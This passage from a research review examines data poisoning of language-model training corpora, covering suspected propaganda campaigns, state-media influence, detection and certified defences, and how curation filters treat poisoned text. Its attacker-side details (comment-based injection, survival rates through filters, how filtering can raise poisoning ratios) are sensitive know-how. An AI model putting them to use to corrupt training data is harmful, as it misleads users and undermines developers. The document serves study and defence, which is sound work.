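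Artists who use Nightshade have a narrower aim: protecting their own work. TechRadar doubts that poisoning is a long-term solution and warns that it may add to the errors people already complain about. Nightshade's effect on commercial models is also unknown. Shan and colleagues tested it on models they trained or updated themselves, and download counts don't measure how many altered images developers have trained on.

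### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of them in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy all their material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other sources. Researchers estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

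The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suspected that the articles were meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote of a "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. One reason for the suspicion is that the sites have so few human visitors. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 a day for one of them.

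*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based network. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, it quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

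That quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks Dougan very likely runs a different group of websites, called CopyCop. In his fuller remarks, in Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025), he complained that existing models had learned from Western media and called for training AI "from the Russian perspective". He may have meant building new models as well as influencing existing ones. It is therefore plausible that the Pravda network is meant to influence AI, but only Dougan has stated such an aim, and he apparently speaks for a different operation.

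The audit also doesn't establish that the articles changed any model's parameters. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story can come from a page the chatbot has just read. Sadeghi and Blachez write of "retrieved data", though they also mention web crawlers. Some news reports, including one from Meduza (2025), presented the finding as one about training data. To tell whether a false story came from search or training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search switched off, and ideally compare models trained with and without the articles.

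Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly poor ones. In April 2025 the team asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

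| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions, but that the citations appeared only where other sources were scarce. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as false.

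Their argument works well for the citations, since a link to a particular web page very probably comes from live search. But the concentration on obscure topics doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because poisoning should also have the most effect on topics with few clean documents.

The data-void explanation also doesn't account for most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The other false answers could have come from different websites or from training data, or the model could have made them up. The study, which Alyukov and colleagues describe as preliminary, wasn't designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

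Articles from the Pravda network have quite possibly entered training corpora. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers removed the network's sites from their data and know of no earlier developer who had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. The material can also enter a corpus through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network. If an editor relied on such a source for a false statement, a snapshot of Wikipedia would preserve that statement as Wikipedia text.

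### State media, with an effect but no proven intent

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had promoted through an official app. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

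Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on samples of such text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news or random Chinese web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction, so the scripted text accounts for only part of the shift.

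The researchers couldn't alter the training data of commercial models, so their evidence about those models is indirect. When they gave the models the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, so the text was probably in their training data. Messing, a member of the team, reports substantially higher rates for newer models. According to Waight and colleagues, human judges also rated commercial models' answers in Chinese as more favourable to China than their answers in English in 75.3% of comparisons.

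They liken the mechanism to data poisoning but add that it doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote these articles for human readers, and the articles entered the corpus because they were free and plentiful.

The balance of a corpus can also shift when some publishers withdraw their pages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Among the English pages they counted, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when many independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, stopped letting crawlers copy their pages. These figures use 2025 judgments of editorial control for every year, but the 2022 judgments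 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the corpus, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. On a subject that both kinds of outlet used to cover, the balance has shifted heavily toward controlled outlets, although their share of the whole corpus barely increased.

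Smaller languages have less other text to balance state media. In the multilingual version of the corpus, state media supply 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets, but only 0.2% in Chinese. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues, who found 1.64% for Chinese in CulturaX, also counted matching text on other sites. Just 12% of their matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, in line with Li and colleagues' figure. Most of the state's text had reached the corpus through copies on other websites, which cannot be found using a list of official addresses.

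## Auditing: whether a corrupted group can be detected

Some corrupted pages will probably get into any corpus drawn from the open web, so developers need ways to find them afterwards. Li and colleagues' survey of multi-modal models sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. The methods it lists for the first two stages all date from 2018 to 2022, and researchers designed most of them against availability or backdoor attacks. These methods typically look for outliers, examples that differ from the rest. A subpopulation attack can use ordinary but mislabelled members of a group, so an auditor has much less to look for.

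### Looking for outliers

TRIM identifies outliers by their loss. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Manipulating Machine Learning* for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a house price. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. In most of their tests, with up to 20% of the data poisoned, the final model's error was within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. But the defender must choose how many examples to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that discarding too few leaves poison in the data and discarding too many removes useful clean examples.

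SEVER, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), uses gradients. The gradient $g_i$ of example $i$ is the direction in which that example pushes the model's parameters. Poison can shift a model noticeably only if its gradients are large and point in a similar direction. SEVER therefore finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most, and scores each example by

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

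where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. It removes examples with high scores and retrains. On a set of emails with 1% poison, a spam filter trained with SEVER had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for simpler defences and 3% without poison.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) apply the same score to a network's internal representations, one label at a time. They remove 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned. Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also works label by label. It splits the representations into two clusters and tests whether one is poison, for example by checking whether it is unusually small.

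Both methods worked very well against simple backdoors. Activation clustering identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Spectral signatures removed most or all of the 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000.

Both teams also checked whether natural variety within a class would hide the poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and their method still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still detected the poison with about 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that a network doesn't need to separate three digits that share a label, but must represent a trigger differently from the class's ordinary features.

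That explanation suggests that poison without a trigger will be very hard to find. Tran and colleagues prove that their score separates poison from clean data if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label's examples and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of each set in any direction. At 10% poison, this guarantee requires the averages to be about $8\sigma$ apart. For forty poisoned faces among 3,500 with the same label, it requires about $23\sigma$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at smaller distances.

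More careful backdoors can also defeat these methods. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures flagged 135 of 800 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests none of the flagged images were poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering rated many clean sets of images as suspicious as sets with backdoor images.

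### When clean examples have the higher loss

TRIM assumes that poisoned examples fit the model worse than clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues show how this can fail with a small artificial dataset of three groups of 20 points. They added 30 poisoned points to one group and trained a simple linear classifier. The classifier tended to predict the false label in that group, so TRIM removed clean points and made the damage worse.

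A locally dependent learner shows why. If a group has 20 clean and 30 poisoned examples, the learner gives the false label a probability of 0.6. The loss is then $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$ on each clean example and $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ on each poisoned one, so TRIM discards the clean examples first. Once they are gone, every example left in the group has the false label. With only 10 poisoned examples, the false label would have a probability of one third, and the loss would be 0.41 on each clean example and 1.10 on each poisoned one. TRIM would then discard the poisoned examples first.

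Gradients have the same weakness. In a classifier with two labels, an example's gradient moves the group's prediction in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the example's label. With 30 poisoned examples, this gap is 0.6 for a clean example and 0.4 for a poisoned one, so SEVER treats the clean examples as more extreme. Diakonikolas and colleagues themselves warn that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than real data, though they raise this as an objection to defences based on loss.

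TRIM's mathematical guarantee doesn't rule this out. For $n$ clean and $p$ poisoned examples, with $p$ smaller than $n$, the 2018 paper proves that the best model TRIM could find will fit at least $n-p$ of the clean examples well. The guarantee doesn't cover the other $p$. In a subpopulation attack with a poisoning ratio of 1 or more, $p$ is at least as large as the attacked group, so the guarantee could hold even if the model failed on the entire group.

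SEVER's guarantee applies to the average loss over all the data, and a rare group contributes very little to that average. The guarantee also requires that the clean data is "not too heavy-tailed", which may not be true of a corpus with many rare topics.

### Results against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and SEVER on the small face model. The table shows target damage in percentage points with no defence, with TRIM and with SEVER, in that order. The groups are among the worst hit at each poisoning ratio, so the group may change within a column. A negative number means accuracy ended up higher than before the attack.

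| Poisoning ratio ($\alpha$) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 | 13 / 2 / 5 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 | 19 / 14 / 9 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 | 33 / 12 / 18 |

Jagielski and colleagues emphasize that the defences are inconsistent, and in several cases a defence did nothing or made the damage slightly worse. But on average both defences reduced the damage at every poisoning ratio, and TRIM cut the largest loss from 48 points to about zero.

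That success came at a ratio of 2, when false labels outnumbered true ones and TRIM should have failed on a locally dependent learner. TRIM probably worked because this model could adjust only about 8,000 parameters. Clean examples from other groups probably kept its predictions close to the truth, so the poison still had the higher loss. On film reviews at the same ratio, TRIM didn't help the small BERT model and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%.

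These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real auditor would have to guess.

The two backdoor defences did worse. Jagielski and colleagues tested them on the worst-hit group of faces and the worst-hit group of reviews. The last column divides the share of poison found by the share of all data removed, so a method that removed examples at random would score about 1.

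| Data and method | $\alpha$ | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before and after | Collateral damage | Compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 1 | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 1 | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 2 | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
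| Reviews, spectral signatures | 2 | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Activation clustering found all the poisoned faces, but it discarded about 1,800 images to remove about 40. The group's accuracy recovered by only 3.4 points, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the loss of so much training data. The group would have had only about 35 test images, so that improvement amounts to roughly one more image classified correctly.

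Finding all the poison is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The method always splits a label's examples into two clusters, even if none are poisoned. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes often split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30. The poisoned faces resembled one another and would probably have landed in the same cluster, so discarding one cluster per label had a fair chance of removing all of them.

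Chen and colleagues offer a better test, which is to retrain without the suspicious cluster and check whether the new model gives the cluster's images the same labels. But a cluster with only one poisoned image in 45 would almost certainly pass.

### Testing one group at a time

Instead of searching the training data, an auditor can measure the model's accuracy on each group with trusted, labelled test examples. This works however the attacker made the poison, but it takes a lot of examples. Suppose a healthy model gets a share $p_0$ of a group right, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to $p_1$. A standard approximation for the number of labelled examples needed is

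$$n_{\text{test}}=\left(\frac{z_a\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_b\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and $b$ the acceptable chance of missing a real fall. The value $z_a$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $a$, and $z_b$ is the same for $b$. For a fall from 90% to 70%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss,

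$$n_{\text{test}}=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.300+1.282\times 0.458}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 29.2$$

so about 30 examples are enough for one group.

An auditor who tested 10,000 groups this way would get about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers $a$ to 0.0005% and raises $z_a$ to 4.42. Each group then needs about 92 examples, or 920,000 in all. The approximation underestimates the number needed at such small probabilities. An exact calculation gives 33 examples when testing a single group and 113 per group when testing 10,000, or 1.13 million in all.

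The auditor could use fewer examples by testing in two stages, first testing every group on 30 examples and then retesting the flagged groups, about 500 of which would be false alarms, on 73 new examples each. By the same approximation, this would take about 340,000 examples in total and keep the same overall rate of false alarms, but it would catch about 81% of corrupted groups instead of 90%.

Even so, the attacker has a large advantage. The attack on faces needed 29 poisoned images for one group, while the auditor must collect examples for every group that someone might attack. Examples from rare groups are also hard to find. If the sizes of 10,000 groups follow Zipf's law, the smallest makes up about 0.001% of the data, and a random sample would need about 9 million inputs to include 92 of its members. The auditor also needs the right answers for these examples, which an existing database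 can sometimes provide, as in the knowledge-graph check on medical answers.

A low score can show that a model is unsafe to use on a group, but it doesn't prove that poisoning is the cause. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the healthy accuracy $p_0$, which is hard to estimate because groups differ in difficulty and few developers have an unpoisoned model for comparison.

### Choosing the groups

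The auditor must also guess which groups an attacker may target, and choosing one that is too broad greatly weakens the test. If the attacked group makes up a tenth of the group that the auditor measures, a fall from 90% to 70% in the attacked group appears as a fall from 90% to 88%. The auditor then needs about 2,070 examples instead of 30 to detect it. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the square of the dilution.

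An auditor can find candidate groups automatically by running the test examples through the model, clustering them by internal representation, and looking for clusters with many errors. Jagielski and colleagues used the same kind of clustering to choose targets, and their attack did far less damage when the clusters came from a different network. An auditor who has the actual model can avoid this problem by using that model's own representations. Clustering could reveal a weak group that has no name and that nobody would have thought to test.

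However, the number of test examples limits how fine the clusters can be. When Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 400 clusters, some had no members in the 10,000-image test set.

Looking for the worst cluster also produces false alarms. If a model is 90% accurate on each of 100 clusters, and each has 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 82% by chance. The auditor needs to test new examples from the lowest-scoring cluster to confirm that the problem is real. Even with clustering, the auditor still needs labels to identify which answers are wrong.

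### Certified defences

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that a certain number of poisoned examples could not have changed a particular prediction. It isn't designed to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced one such defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

The method assigns each example to a part according to its content alone, so adding one example doesn't move the others. At worst, it moves one vote from the winning label to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the result is certain to survive

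$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added examples. With 250 parts and a vote of 180 to 70, that is 54 examples. The calculation doesn't depend on what the examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers attacks with and without triggers, although for a backdoor the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data.

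The guarantee covers removed examples as well as added ones, so an auditor can calculate it from data that may already contain poison. If the guarantee holds for $r$ changes, removing up to $r$ poisoned examples would not change the prediction. Predictions with narrow margins are the ones that a small amount of poison could have changed.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the worst-hit CIFAR-10 group used more than 120. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers, but the guarantee still applies to one prediction at a time. Half of the test images can therefore have a certificate even if none of them belong to a given rare group.

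Certificates will probably also be weak for rare groups. Suppose a group has 100 clean examples, there are two possible labels, and the rest of the data contains no information about the group. If the developer divides the data into 1,000 parts, only about 95 will contain any member of the group. The models trained on those 95 parts vote correctly, and the other 905 vote at random. If the random votes split evenly, the correct label leads by about 95 votes and the result survives about 47 added examples. With 20 parts, nearly all would contain several members and yield correct votes, but even a unanimous vote survives only nine added examples. In this simplified case, the certificate typically covers fewer than half as many poisoned examples as the group has clean ones.

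The guesses may not split evenly, since all the classifiers learn from similar data. If most of the 905 guess the same wrong label, the vote will be wrong by a wide margin, and the certificate will guarantee a wrong prediction. Certification measures how stable a prediction is, so the developer still needs labelled examples to check whether it is correct. Clean examples of related groups could improve both the accuracy and the margin.

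### Searching a corpus and tracing outputs

Most of these methods come from research on classifiers with at most tens of thousands of training examples. Language models learn from far more text than people can examine, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out, so auditors need tools that work on a whole corpus.

One such tool extends an old kind of language model, which predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the same phrase before. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that can do this counting over a trillion tokens and for phrases of any length. An auditor who suspects a particular false claim can use the same counts to compare how many documents make the claim with how many give the correct information, and so estimate the poisoning ratio for that topic. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace starts from the model's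 answer instead, and shows which parts of it appear word for word in the training data.

These tools require access to the training data. They find only matching words, so they can miss a falsehood that an attacker has reworded. A match doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, because the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. Text search can also miss the source of an output. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), altering less than 0.005% of the training data taught a language model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its corpus. The method was meant to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data.

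Influence estimates don't depend on matching words. Koh and Liang's influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if the developer removed the training example $z$ and retrained:

$$\text{change}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss around the model's current parameters. A negative value means that removing $z$ would improve the model's answer, so $z$ is suspect.

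Influence functions use a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, so even approximate versions take a lot of computation. Jagielski and colleagues used influence functions to optimize their poison, which took 5.4 hours on average for the face model with 8,000 trainable parameters. They estimated that each attack would take more than a day on the version with 134 million. They also cite evidence that influence estimates become unreliable in deep networks.

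Estimates for single examples can also miss poison whose effect comes from many examples together. Suppose a locally dependent learner has 100 true and 200 false examples of a group. Removing one false example lowers the probability of the false answer only from 66.7% to 66.6%, while removing all 200 lowers it to zero. The auditor would have to recognize that many examples with small individual effects are part of one attack. The calculation also starts from a wrong answer, so someone must already have found the failure.

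A newer defence, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), uses influence to look for poisoned examples in the training data of models that summarize text. The paper calls searching large datasets "both costly and impractical", so it also offers a test that needs only the finished model. The test makes small edits to a document's opening sentences that preserve the meaning, and measures how much worse the summaries become. The edits affect poisoned models more than clean ones because poisoned models rely too heavily on the position of sentences. This reliance is a known side effect of one kind of attack, and a model poisoned to make false claims about one rare topic may not show it.

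Any program that scans a large corpus for poison must also have an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones. If 250 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion filtered web documents were poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 97 million clean ones. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could flag only about one in 39 million clean documents.

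## Curation: what filtering and source selection remove

Losing clean documents to false alarms matters less when a developer has documents to spare. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about 96% of their initial web documents when building the data for Olmo 3, mostly because the pages were badly formatted, in the wrong language or duplicates. Filtering on this scale will remove some poison by accident, but if it removes a group's clean examples at a higher rate than the poison, that group ends up more exposed.

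### What each step would stop

The second column of the table gives the share of the remaining documents that each step removed for Olmo 3. The last three columns are inferences from how the steps work.

| Step | Removed | Gibberish | Many near-copies | Fluent false text on a rare topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 84.6% | Stops most of it | Lets them through | Lets it through unless the site is on the blocklist |
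| Removing exact copies | 67% | Lets it through if every text differs | Keeps one of each identical text | Lets it through |
| Removing near-copies | 23% | Lets it through if every text differs | Keeps the newest in each cluster | Lets it through if the wording varies enough |
| Cutting repeated passages | 14% of the text | Little effect | Cuts long shared passages | Little effect |
| Selecting by quality score | Varies by topic | Probably stops it | Little effect | Lets it through and may repeat it |
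| Weighting topics and sources | Varies | Little effect | Little effect | Changes true and false text alike |

The first rules check only a page's form. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) lists a typical set, which discards any page with fewer than 50 words, an average word length outside 3 to 10 characters, fewer than two stop words (very common words such as "the"), or letters in fewer than 90% of its words. These rules would remove a page of random characters but not a well-written falsehood.

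Of these steps, only address blocklists depend on who published a page, and they remove little. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first language model, reports the effect of each step on one Common Crawl snapshot. The language filter reduced 2.3 billion documents to 19.2 million, and rules about lines and whole documents reduced these to 3.7 million. The blocklist then removed 1.1% of the rest, a profanity filter 0.9%, and deduplication 49%.

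Deduplication is a good defence against an attacker who publishes one text many times. Removing exact copies cut *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, from 786 million documents to 111 million. But deduplication does nothing against an attacker whose program writes a new text each time. The Olmo 3 team also kept the most recent document from each cluster of near-copies. That rule favours a corrected page over its older version, but it equally favours a recent copy in which someone has changed a true sentence to a false one.

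The quality classifier for Olmo 3 learned to distinguish example conversations and explanations from ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a page resembles those examples. Ettinger and colleagues give an example curve that drops the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. Under that curve, a false document in the top 5% could appear in training seven times. Topic weights, by contrast, scale the true and false documents on a topic together, so they do not change the poisoning ratio.

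### What happened to real poison

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on output from tools made by opponents of AI. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, which serves faulty code and text to crawlers, and generated pages with Iocaine and with Nepenthes, another program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense. They rebuilt the filters behind three open text corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and ran both this output and genuine text through them. The table gives the percentage of documents that passed.

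| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl, English pages only | 33.2 | 46.8 | Not reported |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The filters removed most of the nonsense, as some Hacker News commenters had predicted, but they did much worse with code. The filters of StarCoder2, an open pipeline for program code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Three researchers checked a sample by hand and found faults in 66.5% of the code before filtering and 65.2% after. The result assumes that someone uploads the faulty code to public repositories, where StarCoder2 gets its data.

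Even where the filters removed Poison Fountain's text, they did so mainly because of its many numbers and symbols, not because it was poisoned. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and the rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applied the quality classifier from DCLM-baseline on its own, it accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. In nonsense pages that were otherwise identical, one change of punctuation moved the survival rate under the FineWeb filters between 16.4% and 91.9%.

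These filters also remove poison from published research at about the same rate as clean text. The team compared poisoned and clean versions of the examples from three attacks, and their survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Some of this material has already reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that serve such output, including 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers run all three addresses, so this count is weak evidence of how many ordinary websites serve such material. The team also searched 443 million documents in the released FineWeb corpus and found one Nepenthes page. That is about the number they should have found, since Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from that maze in the period they searched and their rebuilt filters let through 3.0% of such pages. They didn't train any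 models on the material.

### Short poison on respectable pages

An attacker can put false claims on websites they don't own by posting them as reader comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied this method in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages with false claims, then ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters.

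Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages, 28.8% then passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. The chance that a posted comment reaches the training data is therefore

$$0.719\times0.288\times0.404\times0.471\approx 0.039$$

or about 4%. The same pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned ones, a difference that the researchers do not consider significant. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment mostly shares the fate of the article above it. That is probably also why survival did not clearly improve when a language model revised the comments over several rounds.

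Since 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, Graf and colleagues estimate that this route could affect 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl. They note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but in the team's count of commenting systems, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Including only those pages would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%, and spam filters and moderators would reduce it further. Advertisements were not a usable route because crawlers do not capture their text.

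Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had already passed the filters.

| What the poison contained | Share of pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer with a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
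| A fluent claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against backdoors that use an artificial string, but a weak one against subpopulation attacks, which have no trigger to remove. It could even make a false claim harder to recognize. Quiz questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions made up 5.9% of Olmo 3's second training stage, and a false answer in one of those discussions could become part of a well-written question.

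### Experiments that skip the filters

Many studies of poisoning add the poison after filtering. Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents directly in the training data, and Graf and colleagues point out that neither Carlini's team nor Zhang, Rando and colleagues followed poison through the filters. Such experiments measure how a model responds to poison that reaches it. They leave open how much an attacker would have to publish. If a share $s_p$ of the poison survives curation, the two numbers are related by

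$$p_{\text{published}}=\frac{p_{\text{trained}}}{s_p}$$

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to publish about 270 if they survived filtering at the same rate as Poison Fountain's code. At the survival rate of its text, the attacker would need about 490 under the C4 filters and 1,900 under FineWeb's, and at the rate for comments, about 6,400. An attacker could feasibly publish any of these amounts, so filtering doesn't overturn the conclusion that small amounts of poison are a practical threat, but it does change which attacks are realistic. The behaviour that Souly and colleagues tested at scale was producing gibberish, and gibberish is the kind of poison that filters and rewriting remove best.

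Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to estimate an attacker's costs, but an attacker would probably need more comments than that. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would hold about 12,500 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' documents.

In their training experiments, Graf and colleagues also mixed the poison directly into filtered data. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's chosen company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the difference was 2.3 points.

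### When filtering helps the attacker

For a subpopulation attack, what counts is how much of the poison survives relative to the clean text of the same group. If curation keeps a share $s_c$ of the group's clean documents and a share $s_p$ of the poisoned ones, the poisoning ratio changes to

$$\alpha_{\text{after}}=\alpha_{\text{before}}\cdot\frac{s_p}{s_c}$$

Filtering protects the targeted subpopulation only if it removes a larger share of the poison than of the clean text. The FineWeb filters kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text and 33.2% of English web pages in general, which lowers the ratio of poison to clean text by about 60%. But false documentation competes mainly with genuine documentation. The filters kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain texts that imitate documentation and 0.3% of genuine documentation, which raises the ratio about fivefold. This factor is rough because the 0.3%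 represents only about six documents out of 2,000. The ratio hardly changes for code, or for documentation under the C4 filters.

The same thing can happen to any group whose language differs from what the filter's designers considered normal. A simple rule can misclassify a dialect, a specialist notation or a small community's vocabulary as noise. Suppose a word list removes 90% of the 970 clean documents on a topic. An attacker who avoids the listed words then needs 97 documents to match the number of clean ones, instead of 970.

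Google researchers built C4 from Common Crawl, discarding every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise offensive terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text in African American English. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. They had generated nonsense pages from nineteenth-century scientific prose, and the C4 list rejected about half of them because they mentioned sexual selection, a standard term in biology.

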